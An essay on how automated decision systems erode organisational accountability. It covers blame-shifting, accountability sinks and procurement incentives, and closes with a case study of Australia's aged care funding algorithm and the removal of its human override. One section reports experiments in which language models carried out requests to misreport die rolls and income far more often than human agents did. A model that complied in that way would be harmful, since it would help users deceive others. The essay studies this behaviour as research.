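# How organisations adopt automated decision systems and lose accountability for the decisions

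## What it takes to hold someone accountable for a decision

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, classification or text determines or influences a decision about people or their work. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, insurers to assess claims, governments to check benefit payments, and publishers and scientific conferences to screen submissions. Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain a decision to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Organisations that adopt these systems often weaken that duty, and the people affected may then find that nobody will answer for the result.

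### An actor, a forum and consequences

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under his narrower definition, an actor, which may be an official or a whole organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

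Under this definition, an actor who is free to choose whether to explain is not accountable. Neither is an agency that only publishes its files, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting people before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars disagree about the last element, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Bad publicity can be a consequence, and so can a forum's power to block or amend the decision.

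People often confuse responsibility with legal liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. In New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), Ed Smith, formerly chief selector for England's cricket team, distinguishes the terms by what happens when things go wrong. Liability means going to court and accountability means getting the blame, while responsibility rests on moral authority and carries no built-in penalty. When England lost a match, Smith did not think he was accountable, since he didn't bat, bowl or coach, but he certainly felt responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountability from liability more sharply, saying that the accountable party steps forward to answer and the liable party to compensate. Under strict liability, a company pays for a harm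 even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong, so a victim can receive money without ever hearing an explanation.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and his forum is often a parliament or a court. Someone who has just lost a benefit or a job offer stands a long way from either. Cooper and colleagues supply part of what is missing when they argue that people harmed through someone's faulty action almost always belong in the forum, in person or through representatives. The economist Dan Davies, author of *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), supplies the rest. He holds, in a passage that Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes, that a person can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as that person is able to change it. Put together, these ideas yield four tests from the point of view of the person affected:

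1. Can they find out who decided?
2. Can they get the reasons?
3. Can they reach someone able to change the result?
4. Do they see consequences follow if the decision was wrong?

### An overbooked flight

Davies describes an everyday case that can be used to test these requirements. Martin Sustrik, a software engineer who used to help keep Gmail running, quotes it at length in his essay *Accountability Sinks*. An airline bumps a passenger from a flight, perhaps in favour of someone with more frequent-flyer points, and a gate attendant has to tell the passenger.

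When an airline bumps a passenger from an oversold flight, the attendant is applying a rule and did not make the decision. Somebody at the airline decided how many seats to oversell, and somebody decided the order in which passengers lose them, but the passenger doesn't learn who. She may learn why the airline picked her and not the man behind her, though probably not why it sold more seats than the aircraft has. She also can't get the result changed. The attendant has no power to change it, and when she asks for someone who does, she is told that this is not company policy.

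The law can attach consequences to a decision without making anyone explain it. US airlines may oversell flights, but under the rules Fortune (2017) described, an airline that bumped a passenger against her will owed her four times the face value of the ticket, up to $1,350. The airline owed this whether or not it had a good reason, and nobody had to explain the decision, so the rule made the airline liable without making it accountable. The payment gives an airline some reason to oversell less, but the airline can also treat it as a running cost and set it against the fares from the extra tickets. Somebody also has to enforce the rule. In the case that prompted the article, United Airlines had offered passengers $800 and, according to the article, appeared not to have followed the regulations.

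### The problem of many hands

The passenger's trouble in finding out who made the decision is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Committees adopt rules, members leave, and their successors follow what they take to be existing practice.

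Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself responsible, without working out which official did what. Thompson accepts this practice, but argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did. If we blame individuals carelessly, however, we punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or we let a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences.

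Thompson argues that officials are not excused because someone else would have done the same thing, even though this is often true in an office, where people are replaceable. If the excuse cleared one official, it would clear all the others, and nobody would be responsible for something that somebody did. Ignorance also does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. But he finds that the harm may still be larger than the sum of the individuals' faults. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and make or recommend repairs, so that next time we know whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which he admits conflict.

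Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that conclusions about shortfalls in individual responsibility are drawn too quickly and arise mainly from the method of analysis. They may be right, but a method that could in principle divide responsibility correctly is of little use to someone who has lost a benefit until somebody applies it to her case and tells her the answer.

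In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computers and counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three, as Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) restate them, are the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them in the licence. Blaming the computer is tempting because computers now do tasks that people in positions of responsibility once did, and once we have one explanation for an error, we tend to underrate the part people played. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet played a causal role but had no intentions.

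Machine learning raises these barriers. One group frames the task and collects the data, others choose a model, train it and compare versions, and another monitors it in use. Any of them may build on a general-purpose model from another company. Cooper and colleagues also describe a new version of the excuse that bugs are to blame. Suppose a skin cancer detection system that is 94% accurate misses a patient's tumour. Its developers can reply that they expected some errors and that the system is performing as promised. That is true, but it leaves out that people chose to accept that error rate. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that engineers can address.

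### Accountability sinks

Even when one person clearly made a decision, nobody may end up answering for it. Davies calls the arrangement responsible an accountability sink, which he explained in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. In the book, he writes that a sink must prevent the affected person's feedback from altering how the system operates. A Working Library gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff because it improves a balance sheet. Some time later, a guest arrives to find her room unready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but no room. Few people were involved and the executive could easily be named, but the guest's complaint has no route back to him. The bumped passenger faces this problem as well as the problem of many hands, which makes the decider hard to identify.

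Davies opens his book with the hypothesis that modern organisations of every kind drift towards structures in which less and less of what they do can be attributed to any particular person, at least until a crisis comes, though Smith notes in a review that he soon softens it. In a later newsletter post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that some managers build sinks to protect themselves, while other sinks appear because an organisation is making decisions on an industrial scale, and the ordinary idea of accountability becomes hard to apply to a system as one would apply it to a human being. He adds in a New Books Network interview about *The Unaccountability Machine* that a system is not conscious and so has no incentives, only consistent patterns of response.

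Davies's example, from a book by Bovens and Paul 't Hart, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. We can attribute it to the contractor Morton Thiokol's decision to set aside warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. We can equally attribute it to poor communication between Thiokol and NASA, to NASA's shift from aborting a launch over any concern to proceeding unless someone identified a specific danger, or to the competition for budgets that pushed NASA to keep its schedule. All four explanations can be true together. Davies observes that people tend to choose the level of analysis according to whom they want to find responsible.

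We can't infer anyone's motives from the fact that a decision fails the four tests, but the managers may still be at fault. Thompson argues that once the harmful effects of a defective structure can be observed, the people with the knowledge and power to change it can be responsible for leaving it alone. An accountability sink may begin as a by-product of scale, but managers who keep it after a hundred identical complaints are choosing to do so.

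### When shielding people from blame helps

Sustrik argues that limiting accountability is often desirable. Academic tenure lets scientists pursue risky work without justifying it to administrators. Google engineers write "blameless" reports on service failures, which assume everyone involved acted in good faith, because people who fear punishment conceal what went wrong.

Sustrik describes a runway collision at Los Angeles in 1991 that killed 35 people. The air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. She worked out what had happened, went back to the tower and told her supervisor. Nobody punished her, and she later gave investigators a full account. Sustrik argues that adding a second ground radar, or relieving controllers of minor duties, improves safety far more than firing an average controller for an error any of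 her colleagues could have made.

Some of Sustrik's readers objected that Wascher's case is the opposite of an accountability sink, since she came forward and took responsibility for the mistake. Their argument is stronger. These arrangements remove the individual's punishment, but the explaining and questioning become more thorough, and the pressure to change falls on the organisation, which can be an actor in Bovens's sense just as a person can. By contrast, the airline's rules shield its managers, and the bumped passenger learns nothing in return. Another reader pointed out that a review that presumes good faith will miss a saboteur, and Sustrik agreed that relaxing accountability is pointless when someone is acting as an adversary.

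### What software adds

These faults can occur without a computer. Sustrik quotes Davies's account of 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on a KLM flight in April 1999 without import papers. Nobody could correct the error or send the animals back. A Dutch government department ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder. KLM later said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies concludes that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that staff would disobey if the consequences looked grotesque enough, and he doubts that anyone had ever told them this.

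One of Sustrik's readers makes a good case for rules. He would take the worst American judge over the best North Korean one, because rules make an appeal possible. Bureaucracies could already shield people from accountability without automated systems. A Working Library argues that AI escalates and expands this old service.

The airport staff could at least see that they were holding squirrels. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, so a relevant fact of any other kind cannot enter the decision. Sustrik describes a credit company whose cards had room for 24 characters. Employees noticed that some applicants had longer names. The business team chose to reject those applicants instead of redesigning the card, and the applicants never learned why.

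How much else changes depends on the software's role in the decision. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns designers that the degree of automation is a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one. It helps to distinguish three kinds of system.

Some systems' outputs take effect without anyone looking at the case, as when a bank's software blocks a payment. Whoever chose the rule and its threshold made the real decision, perhaps months earlier and without knowing about the customer. Cummings reports that full automation often suits tasks that require no flexibility and seldom fail, but most decisions about people do not fit that description.

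Other systems make recommendations, and a person decides each case. That person can be named and has the authority to change the result, but might not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

The remaining kind of system filters what a human sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. She decides about those 50, but she cannot give reasons for turning down the other 950 because she never read their applications. She also cannot correct ranking errors she cannot see. The employer can still accurately say that a human chose everyone it hired.

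## Why organisations hand decisions to automated systems

Many organisations hand decisions to software because they receive more cases than their staff can read, and every case a person reads costs money. A recruiter with 1,000 applications would need about 83 hours to read them all at five minutes each, but only about four to read the top 50. Software can also produce more work than people could by hand, as when a publisher issues articles faster than its editors could check them. The savings can be real. According to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, AI is helping firms to expand output with their existing staff, and most firms expect it to change their staffing little or not at all in the next year.

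Cost is only part of the explanation. Organisations also copy one another, worry about looking backward or lax, and try to avoid blame.

### When adoption pays

A simple inequality helps to show how these pressures combine with weak accountability. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Adopting a system pays the organisation when

s + b > p × L × r

Here s is the saving per decision and b is the gain in reputation per decision from being seen to use the system. The added chance of an error, compared with the old way of deciding, is p. L is the harm one error does, in money, and r is the share of that harm the organisation bears through compensation, fines, lost customers and time spent on complaints.

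Suppose the software saves an organisation £4 a decision and does nothing for its reputation. It adds an error in 1% of cases, and each error does £2,000 of harm. The expected added harm is £20 a decision, so the organisation gains from adopting the software if it bears less than 20% of that harm. Suppose it bears 10%. Over 100,000 decisions, the organisation saves £400,000, and the software makes 1,000 additional errors that do £2 million of harm. The organisation pays for £200,000 of this harm, and other people bear the remaining £1.8 million. If the organisation had to bear all the harm, it would lose £16 a decision and would not adopt the software.

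People who can't reach whoever made a decision seldom recover their losses, so weak accountability lowers r. A lower r never makes a system less attractive to the organisation, and it makes some systems worth buying that weren't before. With b at zero, every system that is worth buying only because r is below 100% causes harm worth more than the money it saves. By contrast, if the software added errors in only 0.1% of cases, the expected harm would be £2. The organisation would then save money even if it bore all of the harm, so stricter accountability would not lead it to drop the system.

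The inequality leaves out a good deal, including how harm is distributed. An average of £2,000 can combine hundreds of minor annoyances with one lost home. Also, r measures liability more than accountability, since a fixed payment like the one for bumped airline passengers is enough to raise it.

### Copying other organisations

The reputational gain from automating can matter more than the saving. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field alike, a process it calls institutional isomorphism. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, as when a government funder expects every agency it pays to run the same kind of system. Mimetic isomorphism is a standard response to uncertainty, in which managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems to know. Normative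 isomorphism comes from the professions, because people with the same training take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

Organisations can copy a practice even when it does not work better. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can grow more alike without growing more efficient. Harrison (2024) retells one of their cases in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. WNET, a New York public television station, had lost much of its government funding. Its consultants recommended replacing many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, which would "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern". The station came to resemble other broadcasters.

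Officials now talk about AI in similar terms. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), Marcia Hultman, head of South Dakota's labour department, says, "We don't want our state to be left behind." Her department gives businesses grants for AI training, and most of the 40 applications it had received by the end of July 2026 were for training in basic AI literacy. A training director at the University of Minnesota told Tran that client organisations want to equip their people to use AI but don't necessarily have a strategy for it yet. These organisations seem to have decided to adopt AI before settling on a particular use for it.

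Executives can turn the same worry into an instruction. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in a memo that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. Under a rule like that, managers have to justify keeping a human process but not automating it.

Organisations that fear looking lax are especially drawn to screening tools. A publisher worried about a scandal over machine-written manuscripts can buy a detector and later cite it as evidence that it took precautions, whether or not the detector catches much. In the example above, a reputational gain of more than £16 a decision would make the software worth buying even if the organisation bore all the harm.

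An organisation that buys a system for appearances also has little reason to check it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt accepted structures to gain legitimacy, then let their daily work diverge from those structures. Managers replace inspection and evaluation with "a logic of confidence and good faith". Meyer and Rowan were writing about formal structures in general, but their argument applies easily to software. A council that has announced that its new system is modern and fair has little to gain from studying the system's errors, because the findings could undermine that claim.

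These pressures appear to have limits. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms that have not adopted AI say it does not apply to their operations. Their managers would probably have found some use for it if they had feared looking outdated above all else.

### Avoiding blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three groups. Officials can manage how events look, hand responsibility to somebody else, or choose procedures that leave little to their own judgement. Buying an automated system can do both of the last two, because a vendor built the system and the staff who apply its output are following a procedure.

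The inequality above misses this motive because it treats r as fixed. Suppose clerks at a benefits office make a wrong decision in 2% of cases, each error does £2,000 of harm, and the office bears half of that harm because claimants can find the clerk and complain. Errors then cost the office £20 a decision. Software replaces the clerks and errs in 3% of cases, but the office bears only 10% of the harm because claimants can no longer find anyone to complain to. Errors now cost the office £6 a decision, even though it makes 50% more of them. The office saves £14 a decision by bearing less of the harm, on top of the £4 it saves on processing. The harm it doesn't bear rises from £20 a decision to £54.

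Moloto (2026), in *The ghost in the bureaucracy*, an opinion column in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, claims that politicians routinely blame the software when public algorithms deny people grants, and that proprietary code is erasing the state's accountability. He quotes the public policy specialist T. K. Pooe, who tells governments that "you cannot use code to hide from your constitutional obligations". The column does not establish how often politicians blame the software, and those who do so after a scandal may have approved it for some other reason. Davies's point that accountability sinks can arise from scale alone also applies here. People who do buy a system to protect themselves are unlikely to record that motive.

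### What people ask a machine to do

Experiments can test the motive more directly, because researchers can vary how much a machine shields the person using it from blame. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people will have a machine cheat for them. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

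Some participants reported their die rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. One group wrote an explicit rule for each face of the die, so a participant who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie, and about 75% of this group were honest. Another group chose one of three sets of example data to train the program, and about 50% were honest. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose accuracy.

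Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without putting it into words. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost exactly as before. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vague, but about half did so whichever method they had. So the participants do not seem to have chosen the machine as cover for lying, though many used it that way once they had it. This counts somewhat against the idea that organisations buy software to escape blame. It also suggests that a manager who bought the software for an innocent reason may still use it in a way he would be ashamed to put in writing.

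The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and relabelling the dial made no real difference. The stakes were also tiny, since nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating.

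In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that the vagueness of the instruction matters more than whether a machine receives it.

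The language models carried out requests for full cheating more often than the human agents did. Across the die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness often failed to stop the models from cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the exact rates may not hold for the newer models that have since overtaken them.

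These were individuals playing for cents, and an insurer is very different, but the dial resembles the way managers often set up software. An executive can set a claims system to reduce costs without telling anyone to refuse valid claims. If he gave claims handlers the same target, some would probably object when they saw what it meant for a particular customer. An organisation that replaces its staff with compliant software loses the small chance that someone will disobey, which was the only safeguard at Schiphol.

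People also use human agents to distance themselves from selfish decisions. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could pick an agent to share out money for them. They tended to pick the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. But the paper's main result is that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to contribute enough between them to avert a shared loss. Whether delegation makes people more selfish depends partly on the incentives. In the die task a participant gained by lying, whereas in the group game everyone stood to lose if the others contributed too little.

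### Buying a system without inspecting it

A hospital or local council that wants an automated system will often buy a finished one. The buyer lists its requirements, and vendors reply with a demonstration, a price and an accuracy figure. A committee compares the bids, lawyers settle the contract, and staff choose the settings. A buyer with no technical staff can compare prices and features and call other customers, but it usually can't examine the code, which the vendor may treat as a trade secret. The vendor may also have calculated the accuracy figure from cases very different from the buyer's, and the buyer may not learn which cases were used.

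Such a buyer can work out the saving s from the vendor's quote, but it can only find p by testing the software on its own cases, and a small test provides little information. Suppose a council bears half the harm from its errors, and the other numbers are as before. The software is then worth buying only if it adds errors in fewer than 0.4% of cases. If the true figure is 1% and the council tests the software on 100 cases, it has a 37% chance of seeing no added errors. A trial of 1,000 cases would be much more informative, but somebody would have to check 1,000 decisions by hand, which is the expense the council was hoping to avoid.

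A council buying a system may rely on the vendor's reputation and on the fact that other councils have bought the product. Those councils may have relied on the same things, and if none of them tested the product, a long list of customers is not evidence that it works.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a report on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. An organisation that owns its code can inspect it, but its staff may not understand what the coding tools have written.

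### How many organisations use AI

The best regular figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Tran reports that 22% of US businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, 4 percentage points more than at the start of the year. The share was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the bureau's data.

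Comparisons with older figures have to allow for a change in the bureau's question. Until the autumn of 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out much of its use in marketing, administration and finance. In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the rise to the new wording. The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). That change made little difference to the measured share, which Kent Applied gives as 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two surveys with the new wording.

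Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in the spring of 2026, and Willison calculates about 40% by October. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

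These figures are a poor guide to how widely organisations automate decisions. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft a brochure counts as a user, and Tran notes that about half of the businesses using AI in a February survey did not appear to use it for any specified task. Surveys of businesses also leave out government offices, including those that score benefit claims.

McKinsey's survey gives more detail on what organisations do with AI, but it warrants more caution because McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the survey in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The figure was 27% a year earlier. Among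 smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as in 2025 (ITPro, *A striking finding this year is the gap*, 2026). Diario TI also describes a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, based on answers from nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of firms used AI, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

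Several explanations fit the numbers. Most firms may adopt AI because their rivals do. Firms in the early stages of a long investment would give the same answers, and so would firms whose staff save an hour a day but spend it on something that doesn't show up in the accounts.

Some firms have reversed decisions to replace staff with automated systems. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The workers' union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing, and the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. The payments company Klarna resumed hiring people for customer service the same year, after its chief executive conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The Australian workers had a forum in Bovens's sense, which put pressure on the bank over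 its mistake within weeks, while customers stuck on the phone had no tribunal to go to.

### Where automation does better

Often nobody knows whether software makes more mistakes than the people it replaces, and human decisions can be very inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. A customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled her file, and she had no way of knowing this. Software that applies one formula to every file removes that variation. It can also answer within seconds, which matters a great deal to someone waiting for a benefit payment.

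If software makes fewer errors than the staff did, adopting it benefits the organisation, whatever share of the harm from errors the organisation bears. The people affected also benefit, at least on average. Refusing such a system because human decisions feel more accountable would mean accepting more wrong decisions so that people have someone to complain to.

People often refuse to hand decisions to automated systems. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's. Köbis and colleagues report that 74% of the participants in the die and tax experiments who had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves said they would rather do it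 themselves in future.

Dietvorst's findings are good evidence against the idea that people hand decisions to machines whenever they can, but they apply less directly to organisations. His participants watched the algorithm err, and their own bonuses depended on the forecasts. An executive who buys a ranking system may never see one of its mistakes, and the people it wrongly turns down suffer most of the harm.

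Consistency can also do harm when many organisations use the same system. An applicant with an unusual career who is rejected by a tired recruiter at one company may find a more careful recruiter at the next. If twenty employers use the same ranking software, all twenty may reject her for the same bad reason.

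## How a score, a ranking or a formula becomes the decision

An employer that buys ranking software can tell recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several, or it can show them only the top 50 names. Somebody chooses between these designs, often in a settings menu, a staff manual or a regulation, and the people affected seldom know about it. To judge how much of the decision the software makes, we need to know its inputs and outputs, who wrote the rule connecting them, and where a person could still step in.

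### A classification that staff cannot change

The Australian government's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, subsidises care for older people in their own homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) allows assessors to enter answers online, in an app or from a paper copy. The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests of things such as mobility, memory and depression, and the assessor uses those the case requires.

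One algorithm then assigns the applicant a funding level, and a second sets her priority in the queue, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains. The eight levels run from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an expert commentary, Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

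The software is simple. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a rules-based algorithm, meaning people wrote its rules in advance. According to the commentary, the best way to write them would have been to assess many people, see what care they needed, and check whether that care produced good results. The commentary found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need.

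An official called an assessment delegate signs off the result. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the delegate makes the classification decision but must follow the criteria and methods in the rules. The delegate is therefore the legal decision-maker but has no discretion over the funding level.

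Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended this arrangement in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). He said that a person always carries out the assessment and that the automated part only applies rules that have to be the same for everyone. Garbutt-Young reports in *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* that the government introduced the tool after the old system wrongly allocated more than $4 billion.

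Rae has a point, because assessors may disagree, as the insurance underwriters did. But a uniform rule can repeat one mistake for everyone with the same unusual condition. An assessor who notices the mistake is in much the same position as the attendant at the overbooked flight, though the assessor may have the clinical training to know that the answer is wrong.

### How the override disappeared

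An override lets a person replace the system's output with their own decision. The Australian tool had one at an earlier stage, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which traces the tool's development from prototypes in 2020 through a small trial in 2022 in which actors played older people. HelloCare (2026) reports that early guidance from the department had promised assessors an override.

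In 2023 the department ran a larger trial and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding, and it thought it prudent to start this way for a period. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also urged the department not to rely solely on its opinions.

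The department drafted an email for 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme began, announcing an updated manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term services or residential care, but were not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home support classification, for example from level 3 to level 4.

In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presented this change as a clarification. It still called the algorithm's output a "recommendation", although nobody could now decline the funding level it produced. In the accompanying key messages, the department pointed out that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. It thus used the trial as part of its case for a system without human judgement, although the trial's reviewer had treated the removal of human judgement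 as out of scope.

### The complaints and the official response

Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Social Mag describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait. Ageing Australia, the providers' association, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

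An older person who disputes the result can ask the department for an internal review. By 23 January 2026 the department had received 414 requests and resolved two, according to *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from The Nationals Victoria, an opposition party. A Senate inquiry later heard that requests had reached 834. According to evidence at another hearing, the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24.

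Later figures make the tool look less reliable than that 13% does. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that by July the department had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. So the department changed about 59% of the 224 decisions it reviewed. We can't apply that rate to everyone the tool assessed, because people with bad results are the most likely to complain. Some of the changes may also have corrected an assessor's mistake rather than the algorithm's.

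The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so probably fewer than 1% of the people assessed since the tool became mandatory made one of the thousand or so requests. That low rate doesn't show that most people got the right answer, because an applicant who never learns how her answers produced her funding level has little basis for a complaint.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an investigation in April. In his report of 26 October 2026, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he called the tool a "technological black box" and recommended allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.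 The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also doubted whether the department understood the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. His findings are strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool. They are much weaker evidence about how many people got too little care, because he did not test the algorithm's clinical results or establish how often they were wrong.

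The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July that the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored together (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Under the bill, the tool must "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. Notices to applicants would have to explain how the assessor used the tool, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The governing Labor party voted against the bill, and it had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it that month.

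The government preferred to keep control of the exceptions. In June it set aside $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*), but it left human oversight out of that review (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). As the Senate bill passed, Rae promised a new layer of human intervention in contested cases. Egan (2026) writes in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had been cornered into the promise. The promised intervention has become a review route for exceptional circumstances, due to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that letting assessors refer errors to the department would be enough (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*).

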